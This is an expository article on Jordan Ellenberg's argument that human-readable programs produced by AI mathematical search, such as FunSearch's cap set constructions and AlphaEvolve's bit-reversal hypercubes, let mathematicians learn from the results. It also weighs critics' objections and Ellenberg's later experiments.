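# Jordan Ellenberg on human-readable programs as the output of AI mathematical search

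## The cap set problem and a search that returns programs

Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, holds that when a computer search finds a new mathematical object, a short program that builds it is worth more than the object alone, because mathematicians can read the program and learn from it. He made the claim in December 2023 about FunSearch, a Google DeepMind method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and a separate scorer keeps the best. *FunSearch*, the company's announcement by Alhussein Fawzi and Bernardino Romera Paredes (2023), names Ellenberg as a collaborator. He is also one of twelve co-authors on the *Nature* paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023). The main test problem concerned objects called cap sets. Six years earlier,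 Ellenberg had helped prove the best known limit on how fast they can grow.

### Cap sets and their growth rate

The card game Set illustrates the problem. Its deck has 81 cards, one for each combination of four attributes (colour, shape, number and shading), and each attribute has three variants. Three cards form a "set" when, on every attribute, they are all alike or all different. If the variants are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each card becomes a string of four digits. Three such digits add up to a multiple of 3 exactly when they are all equal or all different, so three cards form a "set" exactly when their digits in every position sum to a multiple of 3 (zero modulo 3). A cap set is a collection of strings in which no three distinct strings do this. In the game, it is a group of cards that contains no "set".

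The definition works for strings of any length n, which mathematicians call the dimension. The largest cap set has 2 strings for n = 1, 4 for n = 2, 9 for n = 3 and 20 for n = 4, so at most 20 cards can lie on the table without a "set". The entry *Maximum numbers of cards that would have no SET* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences also gives 45 for n = 5 and 112 for n = 6, but stops there because nobody knows the exact answer for longer strings. For n = 7, the best known cap set has 236 strings. The Delft mathematician Dion Gijswijt notes in *Wiskundige ontdekkingen door Large Language Models* (2024) that 292 is impossible, so the maximum is between 236 and 291.

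Since exact answers are known only for small n, mathematicians also study how fast the best size grows. If f(n) is the size of the largest cap set of n-digit strings, the growth rate is the number that the n-th root, $f(n)^{1/n}$, approaches as n increases. There are only $3^n$ strings in all, so the growth rate is at most 3. The strings that contain only 0s and 1s always form a cap set, because three digits drawn from 0 and 1 add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are equal. There are $2^n$ of these strings, so the growth rate is at least 2.

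In 2017 Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved that the growth rate is at most 2.756. They used a polynomial method that Croot, Lev and Pach had introduced shortly before. The proof bounds the size of a cap set by three times the number of products $x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}\cdots x_n^{a_n}$ in which every exponent is 0, 1 or 2 and the exponents add up to at most 2n/3. A typical product of this kind has exponents adding up to about n, so those below 2n/3 are exponentially rare, and counting them gives

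$$\min_{t>0}\,(1+t+t^2)\,t^{-2/3} = 2.7551\ldots$$

The share of all strings that a cap set can fill therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) still cited this upper bound and raised the lower bound to 2.2292.

Lower bounds come from examples. Gluing every string in a cap set of m-digit strings to every string in a cap set of n-digit strings produces a larger cap set. If three glued strings sum to zero, so do their front parts and their back parts, which forces the three fronts to be the same string and the three backs likewise. Therefore f(m + n) is at least f(m) times f(n). Twenty strings of length 4 yield 400 of length 8, then 8,000 of length 12, so that one example proves a growth rate of at least $20^{1/4}$, about 2.11. This is why Ellenberg, in his 2024 conference slides *Machine Learning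 and Pure Mathematics*, remarked that "even a single large example can narrow the gap". But Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that the true growth rate is strictly higher than what any one cap set yields in this way, so gluing copies of a single example cannot close the gap.

| Length n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
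|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 0s and 1s | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Largest known cap set | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |
| n-th root of the largest known | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2.20 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

### The solver and the ranking

A new record needs an explicit cap set of the claimed size, and FunSearch builds one with two pieces of code. The priority function takes a string and returns a number. The solver goes through all the strings from the highest number to the lowest, breaking ties by dictionary order, and adds each one to a collection unless it would complete a forbidden triple with two strings already there. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it takes the best available item at each step and never reverses a choice.

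The starting priority function returns 0 for every string, so the solver follows dictionary order. For n = 3, it takes 000 and 001, then skips 002 because 000, 001 and 002 sum to zero. It takes 010, which rules out 020 and 022, and then 011, which rules out 012 and 021. No strings beginning with 0 are left, so the solver takes 100, 101, 110 and 111. Every remaining string is then blocked, and the result is the eight strings made of 0s and 1s.

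The same thing happens at every length. In any string that contains a 2, such as 102, replacing every 2 with 0 gives 100, and replacing every 2 with 1 gives 101. The three strings sum to zero. Both replacements come earlier in dictionary order, so the solver has already added them when it reaches 102 and must reject it. A constant priority function therefore always produces exactly the $2^n$ strings of 0s and 1s. At n = 3 that is 8 strings, where 9 are possible, and at n = 8 it is 256, half the present record.

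A better ranking fixes this. For n = 3, one such ranking gives priority 1 to every string whose third digit equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3, and priority 0 to the rest. The solver then starts with 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. No three of them sum to zero, so it accepts all nine and reaches the maximum. For n = 4, where the constant function stops at 16, Gijswijt gives a one-line priority function that reaches 20. It adds 1 to the sum of the first two digits, adds another 1 for each of the last two digits that equals 2, and takes the remainder after division by 2.

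In principle, the greedy solver can produce any cap set that cannot be enlarged, as long as the priority function ranks that set's members first. The difficulty is therefore in finding a good ranking. The solver returns a valid cap set whatever the ranking is, so a poor priority function can only make the set smaller. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) think FunSearch is most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where strict code constrains loose, heuristic code.

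### How the language model improves the ranking

People choose n and write the solver, the starting priority function and the evaluator, ordinary code that runs each program and scores its output. The language model writes only new versions of the priority function. With the settings Romera-Paredes and colleagues list in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, one round goes as follows.

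1. The system keeps ten separate populations of programs, called islands. It picks one island and draws two priority functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It places both in a prompt, the weaker one first, under the names priority_v0 and priority_v1. Below them it adds the opening line of a third function, priority_v2, with no body.
3. The language model completes the third function. Each prompt yields four attempts.
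4. The evaluator runs the solver with each attempt and counts the strings in the cap set that comes out. It discards any program that fails, or that needs more than 30 seconds or 2 gigabytes of memory.
5. The programs that pass join the pool with their scores, and the next round can draw on them.

Two examples in the prompt worked better than one, since the model can pick up a pattern that runs through both, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that adding more helped little. Splitting the programs into islands keeps them varied. In a single population, they tend to become copies of an early success, and the search stalls. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a strong program from a surviving island.

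The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on computer code. Nobody trained it on cap sets, and it did not change during the search, so any progress accumulated in the pool of programs. The published results took about a million samples. Most of these could be useless without harming the search, because the model has no part in the scoring. Ellenberg wrote in his slides, "No hallucination problem because assessment doesn't involve the LLM!"

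The language model and the structure that people built around it both contributed to the system's success, and a good share of the mathematical thinking went into the part that people wrote. The supplement has some evidence for this from a related task, building the patterns that combine small cap sets into very large ones. The full system found a complete pattern of the hardest kind tested in two of five runs. When the researchers removed the solver structure and asked the model for code that lists the candidates in order, no run succeeded. When they kept the structure but replaced the model with random edits to the code, no run came close, even after more than 50 million programs, though the random edits did better than the researchers had expected.

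The frame also requires the priority function to rank every string in advance, without access to the strings the solver has already accepted. Ellenberg marked this restriction with four exclamation marks on his slide. The researchers tried programs with access to the growing collection but got no improvement.

Ellenberg contrasts this with what he calls the standard approach, which searches among numerical functions F that assign a value to every string. The strings with a positive value form the candidate collection, and one adjusts F until that collection is a large cap set. In practice F would typically be a neural network, with thousands of numerical settings or more. This may work, but Ellenberg describes the result as "Some huge mess of a function." One can compute with it, but it contains nothing for a mathematician to read. FunSearch instead searches among short Python programs, and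 its preference for short code makes the results more likely to be understandable, though even a few lines of arithmetic can be opaque.

### The record for eight digits

For n = 1 to 7, FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets. At n = 8 it found one with 512 strings, beating the record of 496. Trying every set of 512 strings is infeasible, because there are 6,561 strings of eight digits and about $10^{779}$ ways to choose 512 of them, according to *X-evolve* (2025), a later paper on a similar search. Combining smaller cap sets as a product gives at most 236 times 2, or 472 strings. Gijswijt says the old record came from doubling a geometric configuration that Edel and Bierbrauer had published in 2001.

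Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs reached 512. The winning priority function takes about thirty lines of Python. It gives a large bonus to strings without a 0, and raises the score further when certain pairs of positions (the second and eighth, the third and seventh, the fourth and sixth) hold the same digit. The authors reworked the function by hand into an explicit construction of the set.

A computer can confirm the record almost instantly, without anyone reading the program. For any two strings, exactly one third string completes a forbidden triple, so the computer only has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that the third string is not in the set.

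The 512-element set did not raise the lower bound on the growth rate. Its eighth root is 2.18, below the 2.20 given by the old 112-element set for n = 6, and FunSearch's improvement to that bound came from separate work on combining patterns. The set has lasted as the record for n = 8, though. Omar Fawzi, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, still listed n = 8 as open in *FunSearch* (2026), the slides of a talk he gave in June 2026. In November, Holden (2026) gave 512 as the best known size for n = 8 in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*. No one has shown that it is the maximum. Sorting a cap set of 8-digit strings by first digit splits it into three cap sets of 7-digit strings, each with at most 291 members, and this simple argument rules out only sizes above 873.

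Holden's own records are for longer strings. He raised the record from 1,082 to 1,104 for n = 9 and from 5,504 to 5,744 for n = 11. He used OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, and proved both constructions with short arguments that a person can follow. The 1,104 strings fall into three layers of 512, 80 and 512, and each of the two large layers is FunSearch's set after a change of coordinates.

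## December 2023 to January 2024: Ellenberg's claim and the first objections

Ellenberg's claim became public on 14 December 2023, the day *Nature* published the FunSearch paper. In Google DeepMind's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes quote him as calling the solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers". He adds, "When I study them, I learn something."

*Nature* also ran a news report by Davide Castelvecchi that day, available as Scientific American's *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem* (2023). In it, Ellenberg says that what excites him most is "new modes of human–machine collaboration", and that he wants such tools to be a "force multiplier", not a replacement for mathematicians. Castelvecchi paraphrases him as saying that people can see the successful programs and learn from them. Castelvecchi then contrasts this with other applications, in which the AI is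 a black box, but does not attribute the contrast to Ellenberg or anyone else.

The company's researchers went further than Ellenberg. Fawzi and Romera Paredes also wrote that FunSearch "isn't a black box", and they likened its programs to a scientist's habit of showing the working. They added that the programs are easier to understand because they are short. Ellenberg does not mention length in any of his launch quotations. Their comparison is also generous, since a priority function records how to build a cap set but not why the method works. Ellenberg was more careful in his 2024 slides, where he wrote that one can read the code and "try to figure out what it's doing". One slide describes an intermediate kind of program, between one that does well for a single length n and one that does well for every n. This program gives a human reader a good idea for general n, and Ellenberg labels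 it "interpretability!"

### Admissible sets

The main evidence for the claim comes from admissible sets, which are instructions for gluing small cap sets into very large ones. An extended form of gluing, which Hametner and Tyrrell credit to Yves Edel, starts from three cap sets of equal length, called blocks 0, 1 and 2 here. The word 012 is an instruction to take a string from block 0, then append one from block 1 and one from block 2. Each word yields a batch of long strings, and a set of words yields all the batches together.

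The blocks have to be compatible, meaning that no three strings sum to zero if two come from block 0 (even the same string twice) and one from block 1 or 2, or if one comes from each block. For example, the nine two-digit strings can be split so that block 0 contains only 00, block 1 contains 01, 02, 10 and 20, and block 2 contains 11, 12, 21 and 22. Each block is a cap set, and the three are compatible.

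A set of words is admissible if it obeys two rules:

1. For any two different words, each has a 0 in some position where the other does not.
2. For any three different words, some position holds either 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one other digit.

These rules keep forbidden triples out of the combined collection. Three different strings from one word cannot sum to zero, for the same reason as in ordinary gluing. When two strings come from one word and the third from another, rule 1 guarantees a position with two pieces from block 0 and one from another block, where compatible blocks cannot produce a zero sum. Rule 2 likewise prevents a zero sum when the strings come from three different words.

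The words 012, 120 and 201 form an admissible set. With the small blocks above, each word yields 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 strings, so together they give a cap set of 48 six-digit strings. That is well short of the maximum of 112, and the method gives good results only with better blocks and much longer words.

### The symmetry in the code

Before FunSearch, the best lower bound on the growth rate was 2.2180, which Tyrrell had proved in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022). The researchers tried words of twelve digits, seven of them nonzero. Two words with their nonzero digits in the same seven places would break rule 1, so a set can have at most 792 words, one for each choice of places. FunSearch found a set of 792 words in three of five runs, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

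A SAT solver, standard software for problems made of yes-or-no constraints, failed at this size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of it for at least 50 hours each and also tried adding constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand from smaller cases.

According to the supplement to their paper, the first successful priority function was a loop with four conditions, each subtracting a small penalty such as a power of 0.98. The researchers read it to find out what it was doing, and they also had FunSearch rewrite it under a new score, which was the number of words in the set minus one millionth for every rejected string that the function had ranked above some accepted word. There are only 531,441 strings of twelve digits, so the total penalty is always less than 1, and a program could never raise its score by giving up a word to reduce the penalty. The idea was that a ranking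 that described the set closely, and left the solver less to reject, would be easier to understand.

The rewritten function has nine conditions instead of four, and it made a pattern easier to see. For each digit's position, the code uses only the remainder after division by 4. That sorts the twelve positions into four groups of three: the first, fifth and ninth digits, then the second, sixth and tenth, and so on. No condition compares digits from different groups, so rotating the three digits inside a group leaves a word's priority unchanged.

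This did not prove anything about the set, because the solver skips high-ranked words that break a rule, and skipping them could have broken the pattern. The researchers checked the 792 words and found that every such rotation turns the set into itself. They called sets with this property symmetric. The three words 012, 120 and 201 are a small example, since each is a rotation of the others.

Fewer than 1% of full-size sets of this kind are symmetric, because swapping the digits 1 and 2 throughout one position keeps a set admissible but can break the symmetry. All three successful runs produced symmetric sets, so chance is a poor explanation for the find. Loops and remainders make a rotation of positions easy to express in code, which may be part of the reason. This fits Ellenberg's observation in his slides that FunSearch seemed to pick up that one may reorder the digits of a cap set, but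 not that one may apply any invertible linear change of coordinates.

The researchers then guessed that large symmetric sets exist at other lengths divisible by three. They rewrote the solver so that it chooses one word and adds all its rotations. They also proved that if the starting words satisfy a modified pair of rules, the expanded set is admissible. For fifteen-digit words with ten nonzero digits, restricting the search to symmetric sets cut the candidates from 3,075,072 to 2,432. FunSearch had failed to find a full-size set of 3,003 words without this restriction, but two of five runs succeeded with it. For longer words, the sets it found were incomplete but still gave better bounds.

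| Digits per word | Nonzero digits | Words found | Most possible | Growth rate at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| 21 | 15 | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 |
| 24 | 17 | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 |

So a person did learn something from a program, and it worked as a search strategy at sizes the program had never handled. But nobody proved that large symmetric sets exist at every length, and each new size needed a new search.

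FunSearch raised Tyrrell's lower bound only from 2.2180 to 2.2202, which closes about 0.4% of the distance to the upper bound that Ellenberg and Gijswijt had proved. Ellenberg notes in his slides that Naslund "recently beat this" but gives no figure. Lu gives Naslund's bound as 2.22175 and also records an intermediate 2.2203 from another program search that used longer words. Lu's own bound of 2.2292 improves on Tyrrell's by about five times as much as FunSearch's did, and it comes from a different kind of construction, which allows building blocks that contain forbidden triples.

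The 512-string cap set for n = 8 supports the claim more modestly. A cap set has no natural order, but the solver adds strings by priority. The first 128 strings it added contain no 0, the next 256 have four nonzero digits, and the last 128 have five. The researchers used the priority function, which rewards matching pairs of digits, to identify which half of the zero-free strings were in the set. They were exactly the ones with at least two of the three matches. Describing the other 384 strings took further analysis of the strings themselves. The finished description resembles the known 112-string set for n = 6, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggested that this resemblance might help generalize the construction to higher n.

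### Who deserves the credit

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a sceptical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, on 7 January 2024. Davis (2024) calls the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted, though he warns that he is no expert on cap sets. His one exception is the episode with the symmetry, which he considers the most interesting part of the project. He agrees with Ellenberg's essential point that this episode depended on human-readable code and could not have happened with a system whose internal representation is opaque.

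Davis then gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it. It is not certain that Ellenberg spotted the symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write "we" throughout their account, as do Fawzi and Romera Paredes in the announcement, and Davis cites no source for naming Ellenberg. But Davis corresponded with two members of the team, so they may have told him.

Whoever noticed the symmetry, a hundredth of one per cent looks much too small a share for FunSearch. People did read the code, check the symmetry, guess that it would extend and rebuild the solver, and without that work FunSearch failed at fifteen digits. But Tyrrell had already studied small admissible sets to find helpful constraints, and in the researchers' tests his constraints were not enough even at twelve digits. FunSearch's contribution was less than a mathematical insight, but it produced an example with an unusual property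 that people could recognize.

Davis's doubt that such exchanges will recur is harder to dismiss. He calls this "impossible to predict" and points out that many exciting developments in the history of AI in mathematics had no sequel. He also notes that the *Nature* paper leaves out which other problems the team tried, so readers in January 2024 could not tell how many attempts lay behind its one clear success. A later case from Ellenberg's own experiments provides a partial answer.

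Davis also objects that the language model was not told what problem it was working on, and that the surrounding code directed the whole search. If the model were replaced with an AI of superhuman mathematical ability that could state the growth rate and prove it, Davis argues, this arrangement would give that AI no opportunity to do so.

He slightly overstates the case, since the starting code for cap sets includes a one-line comment with the words "cap set", which the model may have seen. But the model had no description of the solver or the scoring. His argument is a good one against headlines about a language model solving a famous problem. It hardly weakens Ellenberg's claim, which was that he learned from the programs, not that the model understood them. It also suggests why the programs are laborious to read. A human programmer usually has a reason for each line and can be asked about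 it, whereas these lines were kept because the score went up.

In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (August 2024), the philosophers of mathematics Dean and Naibo class FunSearch as a refinement of brute force, a procedure that generates candidates and tests each one. Such a procedure suits statements of a logically simple form, which assert that some finite object with a checkable property exists. The description fits FunSearch's result, since "There is a cap set of 512 eight-digit strings" is a statement of this form.

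Another of their examples suggests that readable output from a machine search was not new in 2023. In the 1990s William McCune's theorem prover settled the Robbins problem, the question of whether a short list of axioms is enough to define Boolean algebra. The successful run took eight days and tried to rewrite terms more than two million times, but it produced a 13-line derivation that a person can follow. The brute-force label still leaves out part of the symmetry episode, in which people read the search's output and formed the general hypothesis that symmetric sets exist at other lengths.

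### Short programs and explanations

Al-Sibai, in *DeepMind Says Its AI Solved a Math Problem*, quotes Alhussein Fawzi as telling *MIT Technology Review* about the search, "we have hypotheses, but we don't know exactly why this works." Fawzi did tell Davis by email that the team had first tried reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) directly on the constructions, and that it handled large sizes poorly. Searching among programs therefore had a practical advantage besides readability.

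One hypothesis, from Romera-Paredes and colleagues, was that FunSearch, "in a loose sense", searches for solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this helps it handle large problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. Fawzi and Romera Paredes repeated the idea in the announcement and linked it to readability.

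Davis rejects this claim with a counterexample. A program could go through every collection of n-digit strings, discard those that contain a forbidden triple and report the size of the largest one left. He estimates that it would take about 40 lines of Matlab. It would give the true maximum for every n, whereas FunSearch gives only a lower bound. But it would take far too long to run, since for n = 8 there are about $10^{1975}$ collections to examine. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so Davis argues that if FunSearch were searching for the shortest program, it would output something like this useless one.

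He is right about the term, but the counterexample does not refute a weaker version of the idea. The time limit and the fixed solver ruled out exhaustive search from the start. Davis saw little evidence that the language model itself tends to write concise code, but the system favours short programs when it picks examples for the next prompt.

Short programs don't help readers understand a problem as reliably as the announcement implied. Davis's exhaustive program is short, and any student could say exactly what it does, but a reader learns nothing from it about what a large cap set looks like, so it is interpretable only in the weaker sense. In the symmetry episode, the longer of two programs revealed more.

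Specifying the 512-string set among roughly $10^{779}$ possible sets takes about 2,600 bits, or 325 bytes. The thirty-line priority function is longer than that as ordinary text, even without the solver. So although the researchers turned this program into an explicit description, it did not compress the set in this literal sense.

The program behind the 2.2202 bound does greatly compress its object. The object consists of 237,984 words containing 5.7 million digits, and the priority function that generates them is about twenty lines long. Those lines multiply penalties by powers of 0.95 and 0.02 and compare each digit with the one eight places earlier. Romera-Paredes and colleagues print the function without explaining why it works.

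## 2024 to 2026: what Ellenberg's own experiments showed

Ellenberg was already hedging the word "interpretable" six weeks after FunSearch launched. In the abstract of a talk in Madison on 24 January 2024, he called it "a step towards interpretable machine learning (whatever that means.)".

In his conference slides from later that year, Ellenberg associates the word with the intermediate kind of program, which gives a human reader a good idea for every n, as happened with the symmetric admissible sets in 2023. He ranks this kind below programs that produce good solutions for every n by themselves, which people could use without reading.

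He lists two gaps in what FunSearch learned that made such a program unlikely for cap sets. It did not seem to learn how to combine an m-digit cap set with an n-digit one, which is the simplest way to build a good set of longer strings. It did seem to pick up the symmetry of reordering the digits, but that is only a tiny fraction of the problem's symmetry. Eight-digit strings allow 40,320 reorderings but about $2 \times 10^{30}$ invertible linear changes of coordinates. Ellenberg also tried starting the search from functions he had chosen himself, but that did not help.

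An example from number theory shows why he cared about more than scores. The Möbius function gives 0 for a whole number that is divisible by the square of a prime. For other numbers, it gives 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. So 12 gets 0, 15 gets 1 and 105 gets −1. A neural network trained on examples matched the function much better than chance simply by answering 0 for multiples of 4 and picking 1 or −1 at random for everything else. That rule doesn't count prime factors, yet it is right about 55% of the time, against 39% for always answering 0.

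More data can strengthen the illusion that a network has learned a concept. Suppose a network is trained to detect whether a number is divisible by the square of a prime, and it learns to check for 4, 9 and 25. It will be right about 97% of the time, though it tests only three of the infinitely many primes. Ellenberg describes the limiting case as "Accuracy of answers near 100%, proportion of concept learned is 0%." In a short Python program, such a shortcut would at least be visible in the code.

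### Grids with no isosceles triangles

In March 2025 Ellenberg and colleagues published a version of FunSearch that mathematicians could run without special hardware. In their cap set benchmark, they gave each of seven language models eight short runs at n = 8. The best result was 448, well below the 2023 record of 512, even though some of the models might have seen the record-breaking program in training. They also note in a footnote that the system often found a correct test for prime numbers in its first generation of programs, but had much more trouble testing whether a number is five less than a prime, which is formally no harder.

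To study generalization, they used a different puzzle, in which the goal is to mark as many points as possible on an n × n grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Three equally spaced points on a line also count as one. The priority function now ranks grid points, and the solver is still greedy. Since n is an input to the function, a program evolved on a small grid also runs on a large one.

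The evolved programs beat a random ranking even on grids far larger than the ones used in training. One that evolved on the 9 × 9 grid placed 46 points on a 32 × 32 grid, where the maximum is 56. Evolving programs on several sizes at once did not make them generalize better.

When the researchers plotted the rankings, they saw that almost every program favoured points near the edge. A triangle is isosceles when two of its squared side lengths are equal, and large whole numbers are equal by chance less often than small ones, so keeping the points far apart helps. The researchers admit that they had not thought of this beforehand. They then tried a hand-written ranking that used only each point's distance from the centre. It also beat random ranking, but the program from the 9 × 9 grid still did slightly better.

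People learned something general here, but this is weak evidence for the value of readable programs. Every machine-learning method the researchers had tried on this problem produced sets that favour the edge, so people could have learned the same thing from a plot of the points alone.

Next they removed the grid's edge by joining opposite sides to make a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and ran the experiment again to see whether the programs contained anything else of general use. The advantage over random ranking shrank but did not disappear, and this time evolving on many sizes did help. The researchers had the code and a plot of its output but could not say what the programs had picked up. The plotted ranking seemed to favour the centre of the grid, but on a torus the centre is no different from any other point.

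FunSearch also scored lower than PatternBoost, an earlier method by Ellenberg, François Charton, Adam Wagner and Geordie Williamson. On the 64 × 64 grid, FunSearch's best set had 96 points, while PatternBoost's had 110. PatternBoost trains a neural network on good examples so that the network generates more of them, and it returns sets with no program to read. The comparison is not quite fair, because PatternBoost used far more computing power and started from sets of 108 points that other methods had found. Still, a mathematician who only wanted the largest set would have had no reason to prefer the readable method.

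Human choices about the solver mattered a good deal too. Making it add each point along with its mirror images raised the result on the 32 × 32 grid from 46 to 52. In another version, the function chose which points to remove from a full grid. The task is mathematically equivalent, but the evolved programs did worse than random removal.

### Permutations, Bruhat order and hypercubes

The best support for Ellenberg's claim came from his work with Nicolás Libedinsky, David Plaza, José Simental and Williamson during a semester programme on algebraic combinatorics at Brown University in autumn 2025. They studied a question about permutations, the possible orderings of the numbers 0 to n − 1. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January and describes their experiments in unusual detail, including the unsuccessful ones.

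An inversion is a pair of numbers in a permutation with the larger one first. One permutation lies below another in Bruhat order if a series of swaps, each adding inversions, leads from the first to the second. An interval consists of two such permutations and everything between them. For example, 021 and 102 lie between 012 and 120, and the four form a square.

A square is a hypercube of dimension 2. A hypercube of dimension d has $2^d$ corners, one for each setting of d on/off switches, and its edges join corners that differ in one switch. An interval is a hypercube if its permutations match the switch settings and moving up in the order means turning switches on. Small intervals are usually hypercubes, but large ones rarely are. Among permutations of seven items, 93% of the intervals whose ends differ by three inversions are hypercubes. At nine inversions the share is 0.02%, and at ten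 there are none.

The team was looking for intervals with a large d-invariant, not for hypercubes. The d-invariant is a number that turns up in several areas of algebra and geometry. An interval can be drawn as a network with some of its edges marked. Whenever two adjacent edges of a four-sided loop are marked, the other two get marked as well, and this continues until nothing changes. The d-invariant is roughly the smallest number of starting marks that spreads to the whole network. In a hypercube it equals the dimension, because marking the edges at the bottom corner is enough.

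This problem suited program search because a computer can quickly find the d-invariant of any pair of permutations, but there are $(n!)^2$ pairs, far too many to try. The team already had a construction by hand that gave 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and wanted to know whether anything could beat it.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

They started with FunSearch, using a cheap language model, and spent about 10 dollars. Within half an hour it found programs with d-invariants close to 2n. One run at n = 11 produced a program that scored 17. At n = 13 the same program scored only 13, but a second run that started from it quickly reached 21. The new program differed only in the starting point of one list, which changed from n/3 to n/4, both rounded down.

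Both n/3 for n = 11 and n/4 for n = 13 round down to 3. The researchers tried other starting points by hand and found that 3 always seemed best, which gave them a program that produces 2n − 5 for every n they tested. This is a small example of Ellenberg's intermediate case, because each program was good at one size and a reader found the general rule by comparing them. However, the rule was no better than what the team already had.

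AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses stronger models to evolve longer programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it was not public, so in October Ellenberg asked Wagner, who works at DeepMind, to run it. The prompt included the team's own bounds as a hint, a warning that searching would not help at large n, and the goal of finding a general construction. It ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!"

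The scoring also discouraged programs that fit only a single size, because each program's score was its average d-invariant over all n from 10 to 50. Such averaging had worked poorly in many FunSearch experiments. After several hours, AlphaEvolve's programs produced d-invariants above 2n − 5 at most sizes, but these still seemed to grow like 2n. By the next morning, it had found a program whose d-invariants grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs and would have cost about 70 dollars at public prices.

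The program was not easy to read. It had about 50 lines, much of it code that did nothing useful. One search routine almost never ran, and another searched a large class of constructions but always chose the same one. Then Ellenberg noticed that when n is a power of 2, only about five lines affect the result. In his slides *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, Williamson (2026) also credits Ellenberg with this step and calls it "Decompiling into a theorem".

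### Bit reversal

Those few lines reverse the binary digits of each position. For n = 8, the positions run from 0 to 7 and have three digits each, so position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. The full list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. This list is the bottom of the interval, and the same list in reverse order is the top.

Ellenberg and colleagues proved that for $n = 2^m$ this interval is a hypercube of dimension $m \cdot 2^{m-1}$. The proof is easier to follow if a permutation is drawn as n dots on an n × n grid, with one dot in each row and column. The grid can be divided into rectangles of area n whose sides are powers of 2, with a separate division for each shape. For n = 8 the shapes are 8 × 1, 4 × 2, 2 × 4 and 1 × 8. The permutations in the interval are exactly those with one dot in every rectangle of every division.

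Cutting the grid into rectangles of twice that area puts two dots in each. The two dots either rise or fall from left to right, so each rectangle acts as a switch. For n = 8 there are twelve switches, four each of sizes 8 × 2, 4 × 4 and 2 × 8. Exchanging the heights of the two dots in one rectangle flips its switch and changes the number of inversions by exactly one. No other switch changes, because any other rectangle of this area contains at most one of the exchanged dots, and its remaining dot determines whether its pair rises or falls. Every combination of settings occurs exactly once, from all rising at the bottom to all falling at the top.

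The earlier bound on hypercubes came from Nathan Reading's thesis. At n = 8, bit reversal gives 12, compared with 10 from Reading's bound. At n = 16, it gives 32, compared with 22.

| Items n | Reading's hypercube | Team's best d-invariant by hand | Bit-reversal hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 46 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 1,534 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

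Libedinsky (2026) calls these hypercubes "optimal" in *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI*, an account for a general audience, but the theorem is a little weaker. A hypercube of dimension d needs $2^d$ different permutations, and there are only n!, so d must be less than $m \cdot 2^m$. The new hypercubes are within a factor of two of this limit, but nobody has shown that they are the largest.

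The row for n = 8 supports Ellenberg's claim best because it gives a clean comparison between a bare answer and a program. The team had found that pair of permutations, with its d-invariant of 12, before they ran any program search. But they did not see the pattern in its binary digits until they had a program that produced the same pair and its counterparts for longer binary strings. This does not prove that they needed the code, since lists of output for n = 16 and n = 32 might also have revealed the pattern. Libedinsky stresses patterns in the permutations themselves, whereas the joint paper credits inspection of the code.

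Some earlier programs in the run's logs computed bit reversal outright, but they scored badly when n was not a power of 2, and the evolutionary process dropped them. The winning program came from a different line. The researchers point out a better scoring rule. Because the largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, they could have credited a program at each n with its best result up to that n. The simpler programs would then have scored well at once. Under the rule they used, the version that was easiest to understand was lost, and people had to extract the same idea from a longer program.

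AlphaEvolve may also have found a known pattern in a new setting. Bit reversal is a standard operation in computing, and statisticians already used the same well-distributed permutations to spread sample points evenly for numerical integration, including in finance. The logs contain no reference to that statistical work. The link to Bruhat order was new, and the researchers supplied it. They noticed that a polynomial attached to the interval had the form it would have for a hypercube, then proved that the interval is a hypercube. It took them only a few days to understand why the construction worked.

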